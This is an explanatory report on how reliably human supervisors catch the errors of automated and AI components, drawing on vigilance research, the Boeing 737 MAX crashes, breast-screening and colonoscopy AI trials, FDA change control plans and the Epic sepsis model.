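The same result follows from the odds. Before inspection, the odds that a tablet is defective are 1 to 999. A flag is 19.6 times as likely for a defective tablet as for a sound one (0.98 divided by 0.05), so it raises the odds to about 1 to 51. Perfect sensitivity would hardly improve this, leaving about 50 false flags per defect, while raising the specificity to 99.5 percent would cut the number to about five. When defects are rare, the false alarm rate largely determines how many flags the supervisor has to review.

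### What rare targets do to attention

An operator who has dismissed 50 flags in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. That expectation is usually right, but it makes the operator more likely to dismiss a flag that marks a real defect.

Psychologists have worked on the problem since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and had to report an occasional double step. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

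People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner and to want more evidence before they report a find.

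A supervisor of a good model sees defects far less often than that. After the camera removes the tablets it flags, about 949,000 remain, of which 20 are defective, or one in 47,000. An operator checking one image per second for eight hours would see no defective tablets in more than half of their shifts. The 20 percent miss rate probably came from a test in which defects were common, so it is likely too low for the production line. Improving the camera makes the operator's task even harder because the remaining defects become rarer.

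Gaube and colleagues likewise conclude that people are poorly suited to monitoring passively for long periods. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to check borderline grades and answers where they expected the system to be weak. The workshops collected opinions about the task and possible interfaces, so they do not show that targeted checking catches more errors. Targeted checking could also miss errors that the supervisor does not expect.

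Airports partly remedy this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. Screeners then find something often enough to stay alert, and their employer can measure how many they miss. A factory could similarly mix images of known defective tablets into the operator's work to measure how many the operator misses under working conditions, at least for the kinds of defect the factory already knows about.

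### How much credit engineers allow

Analysts in the chemical and oil industries deal with these doubts using a blunter method, called layer of protection analysis. They list the safeguards between a fault and an accident and credit each one with reducing the risk by some factor. They commonly credit an operator who responds to an alarm with a factor of no more than ten, which means they assume the operator will fail at least one time in ten.

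Suppose the controller that regulates the level in a tank fails once in ten years and the tank then starts to overfill. With full credit for the operator, the tank overflows once in 100 years. If the company will tolerate only one overflow in 10,000 years, other safeguards, such as an automatic shut-off valve, have to reduce the frequency by another factor of 100.

The analyst should give the operator no credit unless four conditions are all met. The operator must be able to pick out the alarm from other alarms and know what it calls for. There must be enough time to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and act before the tank overflows. Many companies require at least ten minutes, and more if someone has to walk to a valve. The operator needs a written procedure and regular training in it. The alarm must also be independent of the fault, so it cannot use the same level gauge as the controller,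 because a stuck gauge would then cause the overflow and stop the alarm from sounding.

Nuclear analysts are similarly cautious about sequences of human actions. When they calculate a very small probability that every action will fail, they often replace it with a fixed minimum, to allow for causes of dependence between the actions that the method has missed.

The tenfold limit is a convention, and some operators will do much better. It is still a useful benchmark for AI components, because responding to an alarm is easier than supervising a model. An alarm alerts the operator to a problem, but when a model misses a cracked tablet or a tumour, the supervisor normally has to find the error unprompted. The tablet operator reaches only a factor of five, even assuming independent errors and an optimistic miss rate. A maker who claims more than a factor of ten for this kind of supervision should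 have to prove it.

### What a supervisor needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to propose four conditions for effective oversight. Two of these are causal power and epistemic access. Causal power means that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives them only the appearance of a choice. Epistemic access means that the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it.

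Another condition is self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can the job itself. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, work so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. Finally, the person must have fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk. A personnel manager who has to check a hiring system for unfairness, but is also responsible for inviting only the best candidates, may have reasons to let an unfair ranking stand.

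Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough. The combined miss rate is one way to make that question precise, because a supervisor corrects an error only if all four conditions hold at that moment. If each condition held for 95 percent of the model's errors, independently of the others, all four would hold for about 81 percent. The supervisor would miss about 19 percent, although each condition alone would fail for only 5 percent.

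The same measure can improve some conditions and worsen others. People who know they must justify their decisions may pay closer attention. But Sterz and colleagues point out that if people have to file a report only when they override the system, they may accept outputs they believe are wrong. Time pressure can prevent a supervisor from understanding a problem, and in extreme cases from intervening at all. Asking people to form their own view before they see the output should make their errors less dependent on the model's, though trials are needed to show how well this works.

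Gaube and colleagues developed their framework from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. It turns the conditions already described (timely information, skill, authority and a feasible intervention) into questions an organisation can ask about a particular job. It also distinguishes noticing a sign of trouble from interpreting it correctly.

These questions help to locate a weakness. If the camera's image is too coarse to show a hairline crack, the information is not available and training will not help. An operator who sees each image for half a second may not detect a visible crack, and one who mistakes it for a scratch in the coating has misinterpreted it. If only the shift manager may stop the line, the operator cannot act. If stopping the line ruins the whole batch, the intervention may be formally possible but too costly for anyone to use on a suspicion.

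Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three goals for the supervisor. The easiest is to take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Finding the system's errors while it appears to be working is harder. The hardest is to correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone reliably enough that the person and the system together outperform either alone. A maker's evidence that people can take over after a warning therefore doesn't show that they can find errors without one.

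A second supervisor may not bring another fivefold reduction. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse, with neither clearly in charge. Their framework and that of Sterz and colleagues are conceptual. Both can help identify why oversight might fail, but neither group measured how many more errors people catch when the frameworks' conditions are met.

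### The Boeing 737 MAX

The safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX is the clearest case of relying on people to correct an automatic system and misjudging how they would respond. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional software with no learned parts. Boeing added it because the MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those on older 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. If a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If the pilot countered the movement and the reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

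Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as a major failure, two levels below catastrophic. It based this classification on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the stabiliser's movement and counter it with the control column and the column's trim switches, which also move the stabiliser. If the movement continued, pilots were to follow an existing emergency procedure and cut the power to the stabiliser motor. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the rules would have forbidden a design in which one faulty sensor could cause it.

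Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the tests reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser and not the sensor failure that would cause it. The pilots therefore did not face the other warnings that a faulty sensor sets off. A committee of the US House of Representatives later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement.

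In October 2018 mechanics fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew, joined in the cockpit by an off-duty pilot, cut power to the stabiliser motor and completed the flight, but omitted much of what had happened from their report to the mechanics. Another crew took off in the same aircraft the following morning, 29 October. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times without identifying the cause, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

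Boeing and the FAA responded by reminding pilots of the emergency procedure, and the MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. An FAA analysis that December estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX shortly after take-off. The crew did cut the power to the motor, but the engines were still at high thrust and the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not manually turn the wheel that moves the stabiliser. They switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. Authorities around the world then grounded the MAX.

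Two of the three crews known to have faced this fault lost the aircraft. If crews failed only one time in ten, the lowest failure rate that process engineers would normally assume, the chance of two or more failures in three flights would be less than 3 percent. Three flights are too few to estimate a rate, but these outcomes are hard to reconcile with an assumption that pilots would respond almost every time. Some commentators blame the pilots and point out that the first Lion Air crew coped. Investigators did find shortcomings in how the crews flew and in how Lion Air maintained the aircraft, but a safety assessment has to describe the pilots who will actually fly.

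The system's errors and the pilots' errors were also dependent. The faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to diagnose an unfamiliar fault amid these false alarms. An alert that the two angle sensors disagreed might have helped, but it did not work on most MAX aircraft. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the pilots had fitting intentions but poor epistemic access, and the Ethiopian crew lost much of their causal power when the wheel would not turn.

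In September 2019 the NTSB recommended that Boeing reassess the MAX, accounting for the effect of all the warnings a failure could set off at once. It asked the FAA to require similar work on other airliners whose makers had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop better ways to test such assumptions, with help from human-factors experts, and to set standards for cockpit systems that direct pilots to the most important problem. Indonesia's investigators recommended that designs leave a larger margin so that a wider range of qualified pilots could manage a failure.

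The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, after Boeing changed the design. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree. It moves the stabiliser only once for each high reading, and never too far for the pilot to hold the nose up with the control column alone. The FAA also requires pilots to practise the failure in a simulator, but with the new software a single faulty sensor should no longer set MCAS off.

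## What have trials of people working with AI found?

In the largest trials, people working with an AI component found more cancers and polyps than people working alone. In smaller experiments, wrong AI output led people into errors that many of them would otherwise have avoided. The same component can have both effects. Large trials average results over all of its outputs, most of which are right, so they provide much less evidence about the wrong outputs, which supervisors are there to catch.

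### The MASAI trial

European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening, tested whether software could decide which mammograms need the second radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and they excluded 19 from the analysis (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

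In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2 percent that scored 10. The program failed to score 0.7 percent, and these went to two radiologists as usual. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots on the image, but radiologists were told to switch these marks on only at the end of their own reading. They were also told to recall every woman in roughly the top 1 percent of risk for further tests, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

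The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final figures.

| Result | AI-supported (53,043 women) | Standard (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
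| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 51 percent) with only seven more false positives and 44 percent fewer readings. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue.

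The radiologists did more than approve the program's output. They recalled only 38.9 percent of the 655 women it rated as highest risk and did not recall the other 400 or so, which kept false positives low. The trial cannot show how many cancers the radiologists caught that the program alone would have missed, because it had no group screened only by the program.

### What a non-inferiority result establishes

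MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers choose in advance. The margin was 20 percent, so the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates had to be below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met this condition. At that level of confidence, the result rules out an increase of more than 18 percent, or about one extra interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened.

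The trial does not establish that AI prevents interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a text supplied by the journal that published the trial, reports a 12 percent reduction, but the difference is 11 cancers. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 40 percent of the time. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, rightly calls the reduction non-significant. The headline's claim about aggressive cancers needs the same caution. There were 43 cancers of the less favourable subtypes with AI and 59 without, which the researchers present only as a description. They also say the trial was too small to show superiority, as Hall (2026) notes in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May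 Have an Impact*. A trial with a good chance of confirming a 12 percent reduction would need roughly a million women or more, by a rough calculation.

The AI group's higher sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret than it looks. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers found at screening or in the following interval that were found at screening, which was 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the standard group. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Most of these probably have counterparts in the standard group that were still undiagnosed two years later. Some of those will be found at a later screening, when treatment may be harder, and others might never have caused harm. Finding either kind raises the measured sensitivity. Encouragingly, the AI group had no more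 in situ tumours of the lowest grade than the standard group, and these are the most likely to be harmless. But the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

The choice of margin is also a value judgement. A programme short of radiologists may reasonably accept a small risk of more interval cancers in return for almost halving the reading work, while one with enough radiologists might not. The result also comes from one version of one AI program, one make of mammography machine and 16 radiologists, nearly all with more than five years' screening experience. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to use AI in this way, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

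### PRAIM: a larger study without randomisation

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 sites. Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use AI software made by the company Vara. Two radiologists read every examination, and a woman belonged to the AI group if at least one of them had used the software.

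The software tagged the least suspicious examinations, more than half of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5 percent. If a radiologist judged one of these to be clear, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to confirm or change the decision.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6 percent (5.7 to 30.8 percent). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group. Before adjustment, detection was only about 8 percent higher in the AI group, and recall was 16 percent higher instead of slightly lower.

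The analysis had to be adjusted because some radiologists read the "normal" examinations with the AI software and then switched to their old software for the rest, which put more of the easy cases in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues had not foreseen this and changed their analysis plan. Their new method accounted for which radiologists read each examination and whether the software had tagged it as normal, and gave most weight to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group. They tested the method on a comparison that AI could not have affected and found a difference of only 0.8 percent. This is reassuring, but the method cannot correct for unrecorded reasons why examinations ended up in one group or the other. Some of the researchers also work for Vara. PRAIM usefully supports MASAI's result on detection because it covers more sites and five makes of machine, but it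 would be much weaker evidence alone.

PRAIM also provides rare data on what the software and the radiologists each contributed. The safety-net alert appeared for 2,233 examinations. Radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and the study had not yet established how many of those women had cancer.

Among examinations that the software rated as normal, however, radiologists who used it found cancers about half as often as those who did not. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in 154,891 such examinations, or one in about 7,700. In the control group, where the software also rated the examinations but the radiologists did not use it, they found 25 cancers in 107,164, or one in about 4,300.

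Automation bias would produce this pattern. Radiologists in the AI group typically spent 16 seconds on an examination tagged normal and 30 seconds on one without a tag or alert. But the comparison is unadjusted, the numbers are small, and the radiologists' habit of switching software could also explain the pattern. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36 of these cancers instead of 20. Even if automation bias caused the whole difference, those roughly 16 missed cancers are far fewer than the 204 found after radiologists accepted an alert.

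### When the advice is wrong

To study how people handle an AI component's errors, researchers usually have to create the errors, because a good component makes too few. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several such experiments.

In the best-known trial, from 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

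| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right. These figures probably overstate the danger in a clinic, because no patient's health was at stake and the suggestions were wrong far more often than a real product's should be. The comparison is also between right and wrong suggestions, so part of the gap may exist because the right ones helped.

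A second experiment measured how often people catch a component's misses while using it. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eye movements. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. Unaided readers would therefore have cut the number of missed cancers by a factor of about 3.4, but readers who saw the AI's output cut it by a factor of only about 1.6. The study was small and used an unusually high share of AI errors, so the exact figures are uncertain.

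The evidence on language models is similar. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult a model. One group received the model's ordinary suggestions. For the other, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the cases, and this group reasoned less accurately. The trial had no group without training, so it could not measure the effect of training, but its results mean that a hospital cannot assume trained staff will catch such errors.

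Wrong advice from people can also mislead doctors. When other researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert, the physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Hospitals have long experience with mistaken opinions from senior colleagues, but a widely sold AI component can give the same wrong advice in hundreds of hospitals.

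### When people don't use good advice

People also lose accuracy by giving a good component too little weight. In a 2023 experiment, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues asked 180 radiologists to judge chest X-rays with and without an AI model's predictions. The model alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the model was confident and reduced it when the model was uncertain.

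Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal observer who combines evidence by the rules of probability, and found that the radiologists gave too little weight to the model's prediction relative to their own view. The radiologists also treated the prediction and their view as independent, although both came largely from the same image, so they took any agreement between the two as stronger evidence than it was.

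Sánchez reviews a trial of diagnostic reasoning that had a similar result. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 92 percent. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little from using it. They may have asked poor questions, or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

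The broadest summary is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, on tasks from diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

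This is consistent with MASAI, which compared radiologists with and without AI and found the kind of gain expected from the meta-analysis. The experiments in the meta-analysis are several years old and mostly tested weaker systems in short, artificial tasks. But the pattern is a reason for caution with components that are already more accurate than their supervisors, because a supervisor who cannot tell which outputs are wrong will overrule some that are right.

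### What happens when the AI is switched off

A supervisor must also be able to work when the component fails or is unavailable. The main evidence on whether AI erodes this ability comes from colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

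AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopy raises the adenoma detection rate. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found an average gain of 8.1 percentage points. A much larger randomised study, Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues' *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (2026), covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US health system for veterans. AI was available at 42 randomly chosen facilities, and 97 others served as controls. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that detection rose for endoscopists at every level of skill.

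Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced an AI system in late 2021. Once introduced, the system was on for some days and off for others. The 19 endoscopists, who averaged almost 28 years' experience, found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after, a difference of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

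If both this loss and the average gain of 8.1 points were right, a clinic would gain overall only if it used AI in more than about four examinations in ten. But there are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole decline. Patients in the second period were younger (a median age of 59, down from 62), which should lower detection, though more of them were men, which should raise it. The reasons for the examinations also differed, and were unknown for more than a third of patients. When the researchers adjusted for age and sex, exposure to AI was still associated with lower odds of finding an adenoma (an odds ratio of 0.69).

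That adjustment did not cover workload. The study included 795 colonoscopies before the AI arrived and 1,382 afterwards, with and without AI, even after leaving out the first 100 at each centre. Endoscopists may have hurried because they had so many more examinations to do. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors could explain the result. The number of advanced adenomas found, which matter most for preventing cancer, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after).

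A Norwegian trial has since tested the idea more directly. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
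|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was that inexperienced endoscopists improved while they had the AI. After they stopped using it, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. For the experienced group, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but not a smaller loss of up to about five percentage points.

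Unlike the other study, the Norwegian one ignored the smallest polyps, used a different AI system and removed it completely instead of switching it on and off. It also had no group that never used AI. This matters most for the inexperienced endoscopists, who would normally have improved over the roughly two years of the study, so a small loss of skill from using AI could have cancelled out their normal improvement. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small retrospective study of six endoscopists, found better results among those who had trained with AI, which suggests a benefit for learners.

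Loss of skill is plausible but unproven in colonoscopy. A hospital that depends on doctors as a backup should still measure how they perform with the AI off. This takes little extra effort where the software is already off on some days.

### How far the workflow explains the differences

Much of the apparent conflict between the two kinds of study disappears when their results are applied to the same set of cancers. Suppose that software flags 870 of 1,000 cancers and that its users, like the readers in the eye-tracking study, find 39 percent of the 130 it misses, compared with 71 percent unaided. They would miss about 42 cancers that they would have found without the software. If the flags helped them find another 5 percent of the 870, they would gain about 44. A large trial would show a small benefit, even though an experiment on the software's errors would show serious harm.

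This arithmetic shows how both results can be true, but not why some arrangements work better than others. The leading candidate explanations are features of the workflow, which differed widely between studies.

| Study | What the reader sees | Who else reads |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Risk score at the start, marks on the image at the end | A second radiologist if the score is 10 |
| PRAIM | "Normal" tag at the start, alert only after judging a suspicious case clear | A second radiologist for every case |
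| ScreenTrustCAD | Nothing from the AI during the first reading | A second radiologist, with the AI as a third reader |
| Dratsch and colleagues | A suggested category with each image | Nobody |

One explanation is when the radiologist sees the AI's output. Eisemann and colleagues argue that showing the alert only after the radiologist's own decision limits automation bias. This is sensible, but PRAIM did not test it, because no group saw the alert first. MASAI's researchers deliberately showed radiologists the risk score before they decided, so that they would look harder at high-scoring examinations and recall fewer women with low scores. This probably makes a cancer with a low score easier to overlook, but the trial had no group that read the same examinations without scores for comparison.

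The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD kept the radiologists' and the AI's judgements more separate than the other trials did. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists could not see the AI's result when they read, and that a high AI score sent a case to a joint discussion even if both radiologists had cleared it. One radiologist plus the AI found about 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists, a much smaller gain than MASAI's. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI did better partly because its radiologists could use the AI's information while reading. But the studies also used different software, so comparing them does not show whether it is more useful for radiologists to read independently or to have the AI's information early.

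The allocation of second readers has better support, because the randomised MASAI trial tested a rule for it, though only together with the scores and marks. The rule is weakest when a cancer gets a low score, because only one reader then examines the mammogram, and that reader has seen the score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* gives an idea of how common such cancers are. In Norwegian data, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0 percent of interval cancers.

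The program therefore did not give its top score to 55 percent of the cancers that screening had missed, compared with 13 percent of those that screening had found. Part of the gap arises because some interval cancers were not yet visible at screening. The rest suggests that the program and the radiologists tend to miss the same cancers. If so, MASAI's gain in detection comes from the considerable minority of cases where the program flags a cancer that radiologists overlook, and neither is a good safeguard against missing cancers that are hard for both to detect.

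How easily the reader can check the AI's output may also matter. A radiologist can look at a marked spot in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis may take as much thought as reaching one. Sánchez hypothesizes that this is one reason AI has helped in image reading but not in open-ended diagnosis. The hypothesis fits the results with GPT-4, though those could equally reflect unfamiliarity with the tool. It would also explain why missed cancers are such a problem even in image reading, since the reader has nothing to check when the AI marks nothing.

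The effect of the component's error rate is the least certain. Fewer errors mean fewer chances to be misled, so Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, in which 30 percent of the later suggestions were wrong, does not show how much total harm a better system would cause. But people may also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, as the research on rare targets suggests. None of these trials varied the error rate to test this, and none randomly assigned the order in which readers saw the AI's output. A screening programme could randomise that order with its existing software and staff.

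## What keeps an approved component safe as it and its surroundings change?

An approval is based on tests of one version of a component, in particular settings, with particular users. All of these can change afterwards. A change control plan lets the maker improve the model without applying for approval each time, and monitoring can show that a hospital or factory no longer resembles the test setting. Changes in the human supervisor are harder to manage because they can easily go unnoticed.

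### Three kinds of change

Consider a clinic that uses software to score mammograms and sends those with the top score to a second radiologist.

The maker may update the model. Suppose the old version gave its top score to 7 percent of examinations and the new one gives it to 9 percent. The clinic must then staff 29 percent more second readings, even if the new version is more accurate.

The inputs or the setting may change while the model stays locked. If a clinic buys a mammography machine whose images have more contrast than those in the training data, the model's scores may become less reliable. The software has not changed, so the maker has no reason to send a notice.

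Users may also change how they work. Radiologists who have found low scores trustworthy for two years may start to read low-scoring examinations faster. More of the cancers that the model misses then go undetected, even though the model and the images are as good as before.

The maker knows about its own updates, and the clinic knows when it buys a new machine, but both may miss that the radiologists are reading faster unless someone records their reading speed.

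### The FDA's change control plan

A US maker normally needs a new FDA application before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a hip implant better than a model that its maker could retrain every few months. A law passed in December 2022 therefore lets the FDA authorise some changes in advance. The FDA issued final guidance on this in December 2024 and a new edition in August 2025. That edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes the three-part plan that the maker should submit.

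The description of modifications lists a few specific changes that the maker can test. It states how often they may occur, whether a person or the software will make them, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The changes may improve accuracy, add compatible scanners or adapt the model to a group of patients for whom data were scarce. They must stay within the device's intended use.

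The modification protocol describes how the maker will carry out each change. It covers collecting new data, retraining, testing against pass marks, and releasing the update, including what the maker will tell users. If a new version fails and the maker cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, it must record the failure and withhold the update. Brown and Szewczyk add that the protocol should include monitoring in real use and criteria for returning to an earlier version.

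The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together. Updates that are harmless on their own can cause problems in combination. For instance, one update might make the model more sensitive for older patients, while another adds a scanner that makes those patients' images look more suspicious.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms, as long as sensitivity falls by no more than a set margin. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90 percent and the margin is three percentage points. In testing, the retrained model detects 892 of 1,000 new episodes of instability, a sensitivity of 89.2 percent with a 95 percent confidence interval from 87.3 to 91.1 percent.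 The lower end is above the 87 percent minimum, so if false alarms have also fallen significantly, the maker can update the label, inform users and release the new version without asking the FDA again.

With only 200 test episodes, the same sensitivity would fail because the interval would extend down to about 85 percent. The maker would have to keep the old version.

In the FDA's second scenario, the maker finds that its retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The plan did not include this claim or a method for testing it, so the maker needs a new application. This requirement is sensible because staff would use a prediction differently from an alarm. They might treat a patient who is still stable, or watch a patient less closely because the software predicts no trouble.

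A listed change can also need a new application if the maker departs from the protocol. In another example, a maker retrains ventilator software as planned but has to establish the correct answers by a different method. The FDA would probably want to review that update, because the method determines what the test results mean.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the version just before it. If the maker of the alarm software compared each update only with the version just before it, every update could lose three percentage points of sensitivity and still pass. After five updates, sensitivity could have fallen from 90 to 75 percent.

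The plan handles updates well, but it depends on the maker following it honestly, because nobody at the FDA checks each release beforehand. Its main weakness is that no section of the protocol is specifically about how many of the new version's errors the supervising users catch. The protocol covers data, retraining, performance and release, and the maker may have to train users for an update.

The FDA treats the removal of a supervisor as a major change. In its example of software that helps a family doctor assess skin lesions, the maker can extend the software to new smartphones under its change plan if their cameras are good enough, but a version that advises patients directly needs a new application to the FDA.

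### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known American case of a component that disappointed in use is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of electronic patient records. The model repeatedly estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It never had FDA approval, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it as decision support with little independent evidence of how well it worked.

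In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, and random scoring would give 0.5. The researchers found an AUC of 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

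At the hospital's alert threshold, which was within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 percent of all stays. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the total.

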